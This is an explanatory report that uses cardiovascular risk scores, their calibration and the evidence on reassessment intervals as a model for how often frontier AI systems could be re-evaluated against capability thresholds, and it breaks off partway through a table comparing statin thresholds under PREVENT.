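# Cardiovascular risk reassessment as a model for the periodic re-auditing of frontier AI systems

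## What is a cardiovascular risk score, and what would copying it for AI involve?

A cardiovascular risk score is a formula that turns a few measurements of a person, such as age, blood pressure and cholesterol, into an estimated probability of a heart attack, a stroke or a related event within a fixed period, usually ten years. Doctors use it to decide who should get preventive treatment. Guidelines advise treatment when the estimate reaches a set level, called the treatment threshold. If the estimate is lower, the doctor waits and repeats it after a planned gap, called the reassessment interval, which is often five years.

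Companies that build the most capable AI systems face a roughly similar decision. They test a model for dangerous abilities, compare the results with levels they set in advance, add protections if the model has reached one of those levels, and test again later. Doctors have used their version of this process for decades and have debated in print how often to repeat it, so it is tempting to copy. Nobody appears to have published an attempt to adapt the best-known version, which came out of the Framingham Heart Study, for AI. The comparison therefore has to start with how the medical procedure works and the assumptions behind it.

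### The Framingham study and its scores

In the 1940s American doctors mostly treated heart disease after it had developed. They saw high blood pressure as an inevitable part of ageing and treated only the most severe cases, according to *The Framingham Heart Study* (2025), a history from the US National Institutes of Health. The US Public Health Service started the Framingham Heart Study in 1948 to find out what caused the disease. Researchers recruited 5,209 men and women from Framingham, Massachusetts, a town large enough to provide that many participants and small enough for researchers to keep track of them.

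The researchers examined the recruits, took blood, asked about habits, and then waited to see who fell ill. NHLBI, the federal heart institute that funds the work, reports in *Framingham Heart Study (FHS)* that participants have returned every two to six years since, and that their children joined in 1971 and their grandchildren in 2002. Because the measurements were taken before anyone fell ill, researchers could count how often each kind of person later had a heart attack. By 1961 they had linked high blood pressure and high cholesterol to heart disease, and the phrase "risk factor" was in general use.

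Researchers turned those counts into a prediction for one person using regression, a statistical method that estimates how much each factor contributes when the others stay fixed. Wilson, D'Agostino and colleagues (1998), in *Prediction of Coronary Heart Disease Using Risk Factor Categories*, introduced the Framingham score of 1998 and noted that regression equations had been estimating coronary risk for two decades. Doctors also had simplified score sheets by then, so White (2025), in *PREVENT Risk Calculator for Cardiovascular Disease*, isn't quite right to call the Framingham score the first calculator of its kind. Wilson and colleagues added a sheet built on the blood pressure and cholesterol categories that national guidelines in the United States already used. They followed 2,489 men and 2,856 women for 12 years, during which 383 of the men and 227 of the women developed coronary heart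 disease, and converted the results into points. In one of their examples, a 55-year-old male smoker with high cholesterol and moderately raised blood pressure gets 11 points, which corresponds to a 31% chance of coronary disease in ten years. The full equation behind the sheet gives 33%, while an average man of his age has a 16% risk.

Wilson and colleagues also warned against applying the score too widely. Their participants were white residents of one suburb west of Boston, so the equations suit people like them. Earlier Framingham equations, however, had worked reasonably well in Honolulu, Puerto Rico and Chicago.

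Ten years later, *General cardiovascular risk profile for use in primary care* (2008) introduced a second score. It covered not only coronary disease but cardiovascular disease in general, including stroke, heart failure and disease of the leg arteries. It was based on 8,491 participants, of whom 1,174 had a first event within 12 years. American guidelines have since switched to newer equations, but the 2008 one is short enough to work through by hand.

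### One patient, worked through

The equation is:

risk = 1 − S0^exp(L)

S0 is the baseline survival, the probability that a person with average risk factors goes ten years without an event. Framingham Heart Study's *Cardiovascular Disease (10-year risk)* gives it as 0.88936 for men and 0.95012 for women. L measures how far a person departs from that average. It is the sum of the person's risk factors, each multiplied by its published weight, minus the sum for an average participant of the same sex (23.9802 for men, 26.1931 for women). For someone exactly average, L is zero, exp(L) is 1, and the risk is 1 − S0, which is about 11% for a man and 5% for a woman.

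A hypothetical 55-year-old man smokes, has no diabetes and takes no blood pressure drugs. His total cholesterol is 220 mg/dL, his HDL cholesterol (the kind associated with lower risk) is 45 mg/dL, and his systolic pressure (the higher number in a reading) is 140 mm Hg. The equation uses the natural logarithms of his age, cholesterol and blood pressure values, and codes smoking and diabetes as 1 or 0.

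| Risk factor | Value entered | Weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age 55 | 4.007 | 3.06117 | 12.267 |
| Total cholesterol 220 | 5.394 | 1.12370 | 6.061 |
| HDL cholesterol 45 | 3.807 | −0.93263 | −3.550 |
| Systolic pressure 140, untreated | 4.942 | 1.93303 | 9.552 |
| Smoker | 1 | 0.65451 | 0.655 |
| Diabetes | 0 | 0.57367 | 0 |
| Sum | | | 24.985 |

Subtracting 23.980 leaves L at about 1.00, and exp(L) is 2.73. This is a hazard ratio, meaning that at any given moment the man is 2.73 times as likely to have an event as the average participant. Getting through ten years without an event at that hazard is like getting through the average man's ten years 2.73 times over, so we raise the average man's ten-year survival figure, 0.88936, to the power 2.73. The result is 0.726, which makes his ten-year risk 27.4%.

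For an otherwise identical man who doesn't smoke, L is 0.655 lower, which reduces the hazard ratio to 1.42 and the ten-year risk to 15.3%. Smoking multiplies the hazard by 1.92 but the ten-year risk by a little less, because a probability can't exceed 100%. The equation alone can't be used to determine whether the smoker would lower his risk to 15.3% by quitting, because that is a question about cause.

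The score weights a man's blood pressure at 1.99881 if he is being treated for it and 1.93303 if he isn't. *Association between urinary albumin creatinine ratio and cardiovascular disease* (Kim, Hwang and colleagues, 2023) writes the difference as a separate term that applies only when the patient takes medication. At a reading of 140, that term raises the hazard by about 38%. The medication has presumably lowered the reading, but it doesn't undo the damage from the years before treatment. The same reading can therefore indicate a different risk depending on what someone has already done to change it.

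### Two ways for a score to be good

Calibration is how closely predicted risk matches observed risk. If a score is well calibrated, about 10 in 100 of the people it puts at 10% risk should go on to have the event. Discrimination is how well the score ranks people who will have the event above those who won't. Statisticians usually report it as the C-statistic, which is the chance that a randomly chosen person who had the event was given a higher estimate than a randomly chosen person who didn't, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives a C-statistic of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

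A score can have either property without the other. Suppose 200 people are split into two equal groups, and over ten years 10 people in group A and 28 in group B have an event. Three scores each estimate a person's risk of an event over that period, and doctors treat anyone whose estimated risk is 20% or more.

| Score | Estimate for A | Estimate for B | Events predicted | Events observed | C-statistic | People treated |
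|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 10% | 28% | 38 | 38 | 0.65 | 100 |
| Doubled | 20% | 56% | 76 | 38 | 0.65 | 200 |
| Flat | 19% | 19% | 38 | 38 | 0.50 | 0 |

The doubled score ranks people as well as the accurate one, so its C-statistic is identical, but using it means treating everyone in group A, who don't need treatment by the clinic's own rule. The flat score is calibrated, since about 19 in 100 people scored at "19%" do have an event, but it gives everyone the same risk, so group B goes untreated.

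Something like the doubled score occurs in practice. In *Validation of the 30-Year Framingham Risk Score in a German Population-Based Cohort*, researchers followed 3,110 people in southern Germany for a median of 29.5 years. A long-range Framingham score ranked them adequately, with values equivalent to C-statistics of 0.78 for women and 0.75 for men, but overestimated how many would fall ill. A score can also fail both at ranking people and at estimating their risk. *Framingham Risk Score and Alternatives for Prediction of Coronary Heart Disease* tested the original score on older adults and found C-statistics of about 0.58, where 0.5 is chance. The score also underestimated women's risk by 51%.

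The 2008 equation did better among the people it came from, scoring 0.763 for men and 0.793 for women. *Criteria to Assess the Predictive and Clinical Utility of Novel Models, Biomarkers* (Khan, Greenland and colleagues, 2026), a statement from the American Heart Association, grades that range as "acceptable" in one table and "good" in its text. The equation still ranked roughly one pair of men in four in the wrong order. Medicine has built a large preventive programme on scores of about this quality, so scores in other fields may not need near-perfect accuracy before people act on them.

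When a decision depends on a fixed cut-off, calibration matters most near that cut-off. Overestimating a 40% risk as 50% does little harm if the patient would get the same prescription either way. Khan and colleagues give the example of the Pooled Cohort Equations, a successor to the Framingham score. In one validation study, the equations were poorly calibrated overall but well calibrated for risks between 5% and 7.5%, the range in which doctors were deciding whether to prescribe statins, the standard cholesterol-lowering drugs.

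### The threshold and the repeat visit

The cut-off for treatment marks the level of risk at which a drug's benefit is likely to outweigh its harm. Khan and colleagues explain that the choice of cut-off rests largely on evidence from randomized trials. Most preventive drugs cut risk by a similar proportion for everyone, so the absolute benefit is larger for people who start at higher risk. If a drug prevented a quarter of events (an invented figure), it would lower a man's risk by seven percentage points if he started at 28%, but by only one if he started at 4%. Side effects don't shrink in the same way for people at lower risk. For statins, Khan and colleagues cite an estimated 3% risk of new diabetes over ten years.

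A threshold therefore applies only to one score, one kind of event and one treatment. For statins, the evidence suggested a threshold of 5% to 7.5% with the Pooled Cohort Equations. The 2026 American guidelines set lower thresholds for the newest equations, but according to MDCalc, a publisher of medical calculators, no one has yet tested the best thresholds prospectively. *The Association between Insulin Resistance and Cardiovascular Disease Risk*, a paper by researchers in Taiwan, counted 20% or more as high risk with the 2008 Framingham equation, and this report uses that threshold for the invented patient.

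At 55, the smoker's risk is 27.4%, above the 20% line, so his doctor discusses treatment and presses him to quit. The non-smoker's risk is 15.3%, below the line, so he goes home with some advice and a date for the next visit. Suppose nothing about him changes except his age. When he is 60, the doctor measures everything again and gets 19.5%, still just below the line. His risk passes 20% about six months later, but if his next visit is at 65, the doctor won't see this until it has reached 24.2%.

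The full cycle is to measure, score, compare with the threshold, treat or wait, and repeat. Its weakness is the gap between assessments, which in this example leaves the man above the threshold for more than four years before anyone checks. This delay is tolerable because his risk rises by only about four points in that time.

### The terms on the AI side

An AI model here means a very large neural network, a program whose behaviour comes from billions of numbers called weights. Training adjusts these weights using huge quantities of text and other data. A few companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, make most of the best-known models. People usually use a model with tools such as a web browser, permission to do certain things, and protections against misuse. A frontier AI system is one of the most capable general-purpose models together with these additions. The additions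 matter because a model that can run code and send email may be able to do harm that the same model can't do in a plain chat window.

A release makes a model available outside the company, either as a service or as weights that anyone can download. Internal deployment, the developer's own use of the model, often begins earlier. A developer can therefore be using a model to write software or help with research before the public knows it exists.

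Developers run capability evaluations to test what a model can do, especially in areas where it could cause serious harm. An evaluation might check whether a model can break into a computer network or guide a novice through making a pathogen. Testers also have to bring out the model's full ability, for example by giving it tools or letting it try many times. This is called elicitation, and if it is weak, the evaluation will underestimate a capable model.

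Many developers publish a safety framework, a policy for assessing and managing severe risks from their models. It typically sets capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which the policy calls for stronger safeguards. Safeguards include training a model to refuse certain requests, filtering and monitoring its use, limiting who has access, and securing the weights against theft. An assessment is called an audit when an independent outside party does it. Some assessments are done on a schedule, and others after a trigger, such as a release or an incident.

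The terms used in cardiovascular and AI risk assessment correspond fairly well. Evaluations correspond to blood tests and blood pressure readings, safeguards to statins, and capability thresholds to treatment thresholds. However, a treatment threshold is the probability of a defined event within a defined time, while a capability threshold describes an ability. For example, an evaluator could establish that a model can guide a novice through making a pathogen without knowing how likely anyone is to do so within the year.

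To copy Framingham in full, someone would have to define the event to predict, such as a cyberattack that causes damage above a stated sum with a particular system's help, and the period in which to count it. They would also have to choose which characteristics to measure and collect records of what happened with earlier systems to weight each one. Only then could they set a threshold, and after that a date for the next assessment.

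### What the medical cycle takes for granted

Doctors can run this cycle without thinking much about why it works. It seems to rest on five conditions.

1. The score is calibrated, at least near the threshold. An estimate of 20% has to mean that about 20 in 100 such people will have the event, or the comparison with a threshold based on trials loses its meaning.

2. Risk moves slowly relative to the interval. The non-smoker's estimate rose from 15.3% to 19.5% in five years of ageing. Had it been able to triple in a few months, a visit every five years would have told his doctor very little about the time between.

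3. The subject is the same at each visit. The man who comes back at 60 is the man who left at 55, with the same arteries and the same history, so his old record helps the doctor to read the new one.

4. There is a treatment of known effect. Trials have measured what statins and blood pressure drugs do to the rate of events, and that is different from what they do to the score. HDL cholesterol shows how the two can part. If the smoker's HDL rose from 45 to 55, his estimate would fall from 27.4% to 23.3%, but Khan and colleagues note that changing people's HDL levels has not improved their outcomes.

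5. The subject does not alter its own reading. Patients do sometimes lie about smoking, and nerves can push up blood pressure in a clinic, which is one reason to do as the Framingham staff did: they let people sit for at least five minutes and averaged two readings. But nobody can lower the cholesterol in a blood sample by working out what the test is for.

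## Where did the five-year interval come from, and does the evidence support it?

Committees of experts chose the five-year interval, mostly without data on how fast people's risk rises. *5-year versus risk-category-specific screening intervals for cardiovascular disease prevention* (Lindbohm, Sipilä and colleagues, 2019) found that none of the intervals in the European, American and New Zealand guidelines were based on observing how risk progresses. *Repeat Cardiovascular Risk Assessment after Four Years* (Chamnan, Simmons and colleagues, 2016) noted that the European and British societies advised repeating the assessment every five years without citing evidence.

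The nearest thing to a derivation of the five-year interval is a modelling study that the UK Department of Health commissioned in 2008 for a planned programme of vascular checks. It compared several strategies for people aged 40 to 74 and favoured a check every five years. According to Chamnan and colleagues, the model assumed that cholesterol never changed, that nobody took up smoking, and that nobody who had given up for more than a year started again. It also assumed that a certain share of people developed high blood pressure each year, while everyone else's blood pressure stayed the same. These assumptions exclude many of the changes a repeat check is meant to detect, so the model was a weak basis for choosing the interval.

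National guidelines also set different intervals. Those below apply to people not yet over the treatment threshold. They come from Lindbohm and colleagues; Gu, Gasperoni and colleagues (2025), *Optimal risk assessment intervals for primary prevention of cardiovascular disease*; Sun, Ma and colleagues (2024), *One-size-fits-all versus risk-category-based screening interval strategies*; and Australia's CVD Risk Guideline, *Identify CVD risk category*.

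| Guideline | Low risk | Intermediate risk |
|---|---|---|
| UK, Canada | 5 years | 5 years |
| Europe (2016) | 5 years | 5 years |
| United States (2013) | 4–6 years | 4–6 years |
| China | 3 years | 3 years |
| Australia (2023) | 5 years | 2 years |
| New Zealand (2018) | 10 years | 5 years, or 2 if closer to the threshold |

Recommended intervals used to vary more widely. In *When to remeasure cardiovascular risk in untreated people* (2013), Bell, Hayen and colleagues found that some guidelines recommended reassessing people at intermediate risk every three to six months, while others recommended waiting five years. Researchers also disagree about what the 2007 European guideline recommended. Bell and colleagues read it as giving no interval, while Chamnan and colleagues read it as advising five years.

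Australia's guideline rates the certainty of the evidence as low for the five-year interval and very low for the two-year interval, and it reports finding no evidence specific to its intermediate category. The data it does cite come from Bell and colleagues and from Lindbohm and colleagues.

### How fast people reach the threshold

Bell and colleagues asked how likely an untreated person below the threshold is to be above it some years later. They used the 2008 Framingham equation and a 20% threshold, as in the worked example of the 55-year-old men. No single group had enough visits, so they combined two. In Tokyo, 13,757 people had yearly checks for three years. In Framingham, 3,855 people had visits between 8 and 19 years after their first. The table gives the percentage of people whose risk was above 20% at each point.

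| Risk at the start | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 8 years | After 19 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | 0 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 6.8 |
| 5% to 10% | 0.15 | 0.7 | 9.1 | 39.7 |
| 10% to 15% | 1.4 | 5.7 | 32.1 | 82.6 |
| 15% to 20% | 16.1 | 11.3 | 73.5 | 92.8 |

Most people started well below the threshold, with 85% of the Tokyo group and 74% of the Framingham group at a risk under 10%. Fewer than one in ten of these low-risk people had crossed it after eight years, so Bell and colleagues thought reassessing them every eight to ten years would be enough. For people who start between 15% and 20%, they suggested reassessment within a year.

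The study has no data at year five. Its visits stop at year three in Tokyo and resume at year eight in Framingham. Between those visits, the share of the 10–15% group over the threshold rose from 5.7% to 32.1%, and there is no way to tell whether most of that rise came early or late.

Lindbohm and colleagues had data for that gap because their participants came back every five years. They used a lower threshold of 7.5%. Of people whose risk was under 2.5% at one visit, 2% had crossed the threshold by the next. The figure was 12% for those between 2.5% and 5%, and 45% for those between 5% and 7.5%. A five-year wait therefore delays detection for nearly half of the third group but almost nobody in the first.

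### Readings that move when the patient hasn't

In Bell's table, among people whose risk started between 15% and 20%, the share over the threshold falls from 16.1% after one year to 11.3% after three. Risk doesn't normally fall as people age, and Bell and colleagues attributed the drop to chance. They also checked how much of the 16.1% reflected real changes in risk, using an American health survey that had measured some people twice within a few weeks, too short a time for their underlying risk to have changed much. In the 15–20% group, about 19% were over the threshold the second time. Measurement variability alone can therefore account for every crossing in that group during the first three years.

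Blood pressure and cholesterol vary from day to day, and the Framingham equation multiplies their effects together. At 60, the non-smoker in the worked example had a systolic pressure of 140 and a risk of 19.5%. A reading of 142 would have raised his calculated risk to 20%, and his doctor would have discussed drug treatment with him.

This makes frequent reassessment less attractive than it sounds. If a doctor starts treatment the first time a patient's estimate goes over 20%, more visits mean more treated patients, even if nobody's risk has changed. Bell and colleagues list the harms as unnecessary drugs, more tests, and the distress of hearing that one is at high risk. It helps to average several readings and to measure again when a result is just over the threshold. Anyone who reassesses an AI system will likewise need to know how much the result changes when they run the same evaluation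 twice on the same system.

Chamnan and colleagues tested whether a newer risk score predicts better than an older one. They used the Framingham equation to score 12,197 people in Norfolk at two examinations about four years apart, then counted who had a cardiovascular event over roughly the next eight years. The old score ranked people slightly better than the new one, with a C-statistic of 0.76 against 0.75. The new score moved a net 7.5% of the people who later had events into a higher risk category, but it also moved up a net 12.3% of those who had no event.

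That tally is a bit harsh, since someone can be at higher risk and still not develop cardiovascular disease. The average risk estimate rose from 15.5% to 17.5% between the two examinations, but recalculating the second score with each person's age at the first gave an average of 15.3%. Ageing therefore accounted for the whole average rise, which a doctor could have calculated without re-examining anyone. Individuals did change in other ways, though, and the examinations were only four years apart. Combining the two scores helped somewhat more among people with a longer gap between examinations.

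Many doctors don't follow the official interval. In *Factors influencing general practitioners' decisions about cardiovascular disease risk reassessment*, McKinn, Bonner and colleagues (2016) gave 144 Australian GPs eleven invented patients each and asked when they would reassess them. The guideline at the time advised two years for people at low risk and 6 to 12 months for those at moderate risk. The GPs would have recalled 71% of all the patients, and 52% of those at low risk, within six months. In separate interviews, GPs said they reassessed patients to keep them motivated, to prepare them for the idea of taking drugs, or because the patients wanted a blood test. These may be good reasons to see a patient, but they have little to do with how fast risk rises, and at such short intervals much of the change in the score will be noise.

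### Schedules that depend on distance from the threshold

Lindbohm and colleagues then looked for a better schedule. They followed 6,964 civil servants in London, aged 50 on average at the start, for a mean of 22 years. At each examination they put people into four categories by their ten-year risk of a major event: low (under 2.5%), intermediate-low (2.5% to 5%), intermediate-high (5% to 7.5%) and high (7.5% or more, the level at which American guidelines suggested considering a statin). They calculated risk with a standard American calculator, which they first revised because it overestimated risk in this group.

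Examinations five years apart don't show when a person changed category between them, so the researchers fitted a multistate Markov model. The model treats each category as a state, adds two final states (a major cardiovascular event, and death from another cause), and estimates the rate at which people move from one state to another. "Markov" refers to the assumption that a person's chance of moving depends only on their current state, not on how they got there or how long they have been in it. The rates can be used to calculate how likely a person in one state is to be in another after any number of years. The average stay in a state is one divided by the total rate of leaving it.

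The average stays were 8.7 years in the low category, 7.2 years in intermediate-low and 3.9 years in intermediate-high. Under the model's assumption, an average stay of 3.9 years means that a person has about a 23% chance of leaving the category in any given year. Risk rises faster as it nears the threshold, so an interval that suits people in the low category will be too long for those near the threshold.

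From these figures the researchers estimated that reaching the high category took 19.8 years from low, 11.1 from intermediate-low and 3.9 from intermediate-high. These totals are sums of the time spent in each category (8.7 + 7.2 + 3.9 = 19.8), as though everyone only moved up, one category at a time. In the same model, about 24% of people who left the intermediate-high category moved down, so the typical time to reach the high category was presumably longer.

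Next they used the model to compare how many person-years people would spend above the threshold before a doctor noticed under different schedules. (Two people above it for one year each make two person-years.) Checking everybody every five years gave a total of 7,866. Checking low-risk people every seven years, intermediate-low every four and intermediate-high every year gave 2,973, a fall of 62%. The total cost would be about the same, because the savings from earlier treatment would cover the extra visits.

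All 21 of the risk-based schedules tested beat the uniform five-year one, probably because each reassesses the intermediate-high group after one or two years. A 10-5-2 schedule reassesses low-risk people every ten years, the intermediate-low group every five and the intermediate-high group every two. Although low-risk people wait twice as long, this schedule still cuts unrecognised time at high risk by 32%, and it would save England and Wales an estimated £15 million a year.

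Sun and colleagues repeated the exercise with 28,624 people in China, where the guideline interval is three years. Their best schedule, 6-3-2, reduced unrecognised time by 17.9%. The gain was smaller, as one would expect, since a three-year interval leaves less delay to remove.

Gu and colleagues had far more data, the records of 2.08 million patients of British GPs between 2004 and 2019, and asked a more direct question. They estimated each person's crossing time, the time from an assessment until the person's risk passes the British threshold of 10%. They used a method called two-stage landmarking. At each landmark age (40, 45 and so on up to 80), they analysed everyone who was still free of cardiovascular disease and not on a statin.

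In the first stage they fitted a line, with its own starting level and slope, to each person's blood pressure, cholesterol, weight and smoking. GP records are patchy, and someone may have only one or two readings, so the model fills in the rest using the pattern in everybody else's data. In the second stage they fitted a regression that converts the estimated values into a risk of cardiovascular disease. They then predicted each person's values and risk for every year after the landmark, up to ten years. The crossing time is when the predicted risk goes above 10%.

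These crossings are predicted rather than observed. The model assumes that blood pressure and cholesterol change in straight lines. Because the records covered only 15 years, the researchers had to predict five-year risks and multiply them by about three for the youngest people and two for the oldest. Two million records make the averages precise, but they can't correct any errors introduced by the straight-line assumption or the scaling.

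To turn crossing times into a schedule, Gu and colleagues divided people by sex and starting risk and took a percentile of the crossing times in each group. At the median, half the group is expected to cross before the next check. At the 10th percentile, only a tenth is. The median gave men intervals of 2, 5, 9 and 10 years, running from those just under the threshold to those furthest below it, and gave women 2, 6, 10 and 10. Results for the whole population look like this:

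| Schedule | Reassessments per person in 10 years | Over the threshold by the first one | Average waiting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every 5 years | 2 | 29.1% | 2.49 years |
| Median crossing time | 1.83 | 39.3% | 1.54 years |
| 25th percentile | 2.75 | 25.2% | 1.13 years |
| 10th percentile | 2.97 | 15.4% | 0.75 years |

Waiting time is how long someone stays above the threshold before their next assessment. The median schedule shortens it by almost a year with slightly fewer visits, and Gu and colleagues recommend a version that also takes age into account. But under the median schedule, more people have already crossed the threshold by their first reassessment (39.3% compared with 29.1%).

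A change of schedule can raise the share of people who have crossed the threshold by their first check and also shorten the time they have waited since crossing. Suppose ten people cross after one year and another ten after eight. If the doctor checks everyone at year five, the first ten have already waited four years and the others are still below the threshold. If the doctor instead checks the first ten at year two and the others at year nine, all twenty have crossed by their first check, but each has waited only a year. Checking the slower group later raises the share, and checking the faster group sooner shortens the wait.

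Which column matters more depends on how harmful it is to be above the threshold for a while. Multiplying the last two columns gives the average time per person above the threshold before the first check, which is about 0.72 years for the five-year schedule and 0.61 for the median one. That is an improvement of about a sixth, compared with two-fifths when judged by waiting time alone. The measure is rough because the first checks fall at different times. The 25th-percentile schedule does better than the five-year one on both columns but requires about 38% more visits.

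The averages also combine very different results for men and women. With a check every five years, 44.4% of men have crossed the 10% threshold by the first check, compared with 19% of women. The median schedule gives men slightly more visits than they have now and women noticeably fewer. Almost every man in the data was already over 10% by age 65, and almost every woman by 75, so there is little point in predicting when they will cross after those ages.

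It's encouraging that the three studies recommend similar intervals despite using different scores and thresholds (20%, 7.5% and 10%). They suggest reassessing people just under the threshold after one to three years and people far below it after seven to ten. Five years is too long for the first group and needlessly short for the second. Anyone planning to reassess AI systems could likewise base the interval on a system's distance from a threshold, but there is no special reason to choose five years. They would also have to choose a percentile, the share of systems that may be past a threshold before the next assessment, which a uniform interval leaves unstated.

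### Does repeated scoring prevent heart attacks?

The benefit described so far is that people spend less time above a threshold without anyone knowing. Lindbohm and colleagues also reported that the 7-4-1 schedule would prevent 8% of major cardiovascular events, or 49 out of 617. They did not observe this reduction but calculated it, by assuming that a year of statin treatment prevents 0.01 events per person and multiplying that by the 4,894 person-years saved. They used the same method to calculate a gain of 44 quality-adjusted life-years (QALYs, which count a year in full health as one). Gu and colleagues mistakenly describe this gain as a reduction.

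Any reassessment schedule would miss some cardiovascular events, because a large enough group at low risk still has many heart attacks. In the London study, 42% of major events occurred in people whose latest check had put them at low or intermediate risk. Even on the model's own figures, the 7-4-1 schedule would reduce that only to 34%. In Tokyo, 79 people developed cardiovascular disease within three years, and only three of them had crossed the 20% threshold first.

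Randomised trials have not shown that scoring people's cardiovascular risk prevents cardiovascular events. *Clinical effects of cardiovascular risk scores in people without cardiovascular disease* (2017), a review by the medical-evidence organisation Cochrane, covered 41 trials in which some patients or clinics received risk scores and others carried on as usual. Three of the trials, with 99,070 participants, counted cardiovascular events. The rate was 5.4% with scores and 5.3% without. The ratio between the two was 1.01, with a plausible range from 5% fewer events with scores to 8% more. Cochrane rated this evidence as low quality.

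General health checks, which usually include the same measurements, have been no more successful. A 2019 Cochrane review used 11 trials, with 21,535 deaths among 233,298 people, to conclude with high certainty that the checks have little or no effect on the risk of dying. *General Health Checks in Adults for Reducing Disease-Related Morbidity and Mortality*, a summary of that review for family doctors, reports heart disease in 65 per 1,000 people offered checks and 66 per 1,000 of those not offered them. The rates for stroke were 30 and 29 per 1,000.

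Few of the trials resemble the medical cycle as closely as Inter99, which began in Copenhagen in 1999. *Neighborhood social capital is associated with participation in health checks*, a later analysis of who took part, describes the design. Researchers picked 13,016 of 61,301 residents at random, invited them to a health check and estimated their ten-year risk of heart disease. The other 48,285 served as controls. Everyone who came got advice on smoking, diet, alcohol and exercise, and those at high risk could join six group sessions. According to *Hypertension genetic risk score is associated with burden of coronary heart disease*, a study of the trial's participants, people had up to four rounds of examination and counselling over five years. The trial's main report, in 2014, found no effect on heart disease, stroke or deaths after ten years.

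*Effectiveness and cost-effectiveness of general health checks in adults* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) updated the evidence to July 2025. None of the four randomised trials that counted cardiovascular events in the general population found a significant reduction. In one of them, the Danish DanMONICA trial, researchers invited people to up to three checks and followed them for 30 years. The rate of heart disease was the same in both groups, and strokes were 14% more common among those invited. Wang and colleagues also report that in parts of Copenhagen where many people took up the Inter99 invitation, women had a 32% higher risk of death than controls, though with so many subgroups to examine, that could easily be chance.

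Results from studies without randomisation are much more favourable. In one Chinese study of 625,279 older adults, people who had regular checks died at less than half the rate of people who didn't. A health check could not plausibly have an effect that large. People who attend checks tend to be healthier to begin with. Chamnan and colleagues saw this in Norfolk, where people who returned for the second examination had better risk profiles than those who didn't.

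The trials appear to contradict the model's 8% benefit. Introducing risk scores where there were none should have a larger effect than changing the dates of reassessment, yet the range in Cochrane's review of risk scores excludes an 8% fall.

Part of the explanation is that the trials tested a weaker intervention than the model assumes. Only 52% of those invited to Inter99 came to the first check, and the trial offered advice but no drugs. DanMONICA had 30 years of follow-up, so it must have begun before statins were in common use. The control groups also had doctors, who measure blood pressure as part of routine care.

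The larger part of the explanation may be that the scores changed few patients' treatment. In Cochrane's review, 15.7% of higher-risk patients started or increased a cholesterol drug when their doctors had risk scores, compared with 10.7% otherwise. For blood pressure drugs, the figures were 17.2% and 11.4%. So for each kind of drug, the scores changed treatment for five or six patients in every hundred. According to Gu and colleagues, each kind lowers a person's risk by 20% to 25%. If five or six more patients in a hundred take each, the group should have roughly 2% to 3% fewer events, a difference too small for even trials with 99,070 people to detect reliably. The result is therefore consistent with the drugs working well and the score making little difference to who takes them.

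Lindbohm's model assumes that once a check finds someone above the threshold, treatment follows and brings roughly the benefit seen in drug trials. One GP interviewed by McKinn and colleagues described a new patient who had had his cholesterol tested every three months for two years but wouldn't change his habits or take a statin. The GP wondered what the tests were for, other than "so we can have the same conversation". A shorter interval would not help that man, nor would it make an AI system safer if its developer kept the same safeguards whatever the evaluation found.

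Some evidence suggests that checks help more when they concentrate on people at high risk. Wang and colleagues describe an early trial in which men with a systolic pressure of 175 or more had 30% fewer strokes over ten years, although checks did not help the other men. The high-risk men were compared with historical records, which is weaker evidence than a comparison with a randomised control group. Still, the result agrees with the studies of intervals, which also support seeing people near or above the threshold more often and leaving the rest alone.

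Lindbohm and colleagues thought trials comparing schedules directly would ultimately settle the matter. The later studies from China and Britain also used models rather than trials, and the recommended interval in Britain is still five years.

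## What happens when the risk score itself goes out of date?

A better interval only helps if the score is still accurate when the patient comes back. The non-smoker in the worked example had an estimated risk of 19.5% at 60 and 24.2% at 65, so his doctor discusses drug treatment at the later visit. But if heart disease has become less common since researchers fitted the Framingham equation, and an average man's ten-year risk is now 7% instead of 11%, the patient's true risk at 65 is about 16%. That is below the 20% threshold, so the doctor reaches the wrong conclusion despite seeing him on schedule and measuring everything correctly.

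Statisticians call this loss of accuracy over time calibration drift. It is easy to confuse with two other changes. A person's own risk can rise, as this man's does with age. A guideline committee can also move the threshold for treatment. If it chose 15%, a man whose risk was 16% would qualify although neither he nor the score had changed. Reassessing a patient detects only a change in that patient. Detecting drift requires comparing the score's predictions with what happened to a large number of people, and a doctor has to read the guideline to find out about a new threshold.

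The same confusion is possible with AI. A system may become more dangerous, the tests may become a worse guide to the danger, or the developer may change its thresholds. Running the same tests again would show only whether the system had changed.

### From Framingham to PREVENT

American doctors have moved from the Framingham scores to the Pooled Cohort Equations, which date from 2013, and then to a set of equations called PREVENT (Predicting Risk of CVD Events). *Guideline on the Management of Dyslipidemia* (Blumenthal, Morris and colleagues, 2026), published in March 2026, adopted PREVENT for decisions about cholesterol drugs. It faults the Pooled Cohort Equations because researchers fitted them to about 25,000 people, some born before 1930, whose lifetime exposure to risk factors differed from that of people now in middle age.

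Researchers developed the PREVENT equations with data from about 3.3 million American adults and tested them on another 3.3 million. The equations leave out race, which the Pooled Cohort Equations included, and add kidney function and statin use. The version for statin decisions predicts heart attacks, coronary deaths and strokes, as the Pooled Cohort Equations do, so the two can be compared directly. The 2008 Framingham equation also counts heart failure and other conditions, which is one reason its 20% threshold looks so high beside the newer ones.

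PREVENT usually gives an estimate 40% to 50% lower than the Pooled Cohort Equations do for the same risk factors. A patient whose estimated risk was 10% would now get an estimate of 5% or 6%. The two scores rank people by risk about equally well, so nearly all the improvement is in calibration.

*Changes in statin therapy eligibility under the 2026 versus 2018 dyslipidemia guidelines* (Spitz, Metlock and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that the older equations overestimate present-day risk by 40% to 80%. Correcting this would mean lowering the estimates by 29% to 44%, which roughly fits the size of PREVENT's correction.

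Drift explains only part of the gap. The panel that adopted the Pooled Cohort Equations in 2013 already suspected that they overestimated risk, so some of the error was probably there from the start. PREVENT also accounts for deaths from other causes, which lowers the estimate even if heart disease is as common as ever, because someone who dies of cancer in year four can't have a heart attack in year eight.

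### Which old threshold did 3% replace?

A lower estimate compared with an unchanged threshold means fewer people treated. Spitz and colleagues cite a projection that using PREVENT with the old 7.5% threshold would have made about 14.3 million fewer American adults eligible for statins. The guideline panel therefore lowered the thresholds too, and published a table of approximate equivalents:

| Score | Low | Borderline | Intermediate | High |
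|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled Cohort Equations | under 5% | 5–7.5% | 7.5–20% | 20% or more |
| PREVENT | under 3% | 3–5% | 5–10% | 10% or more |

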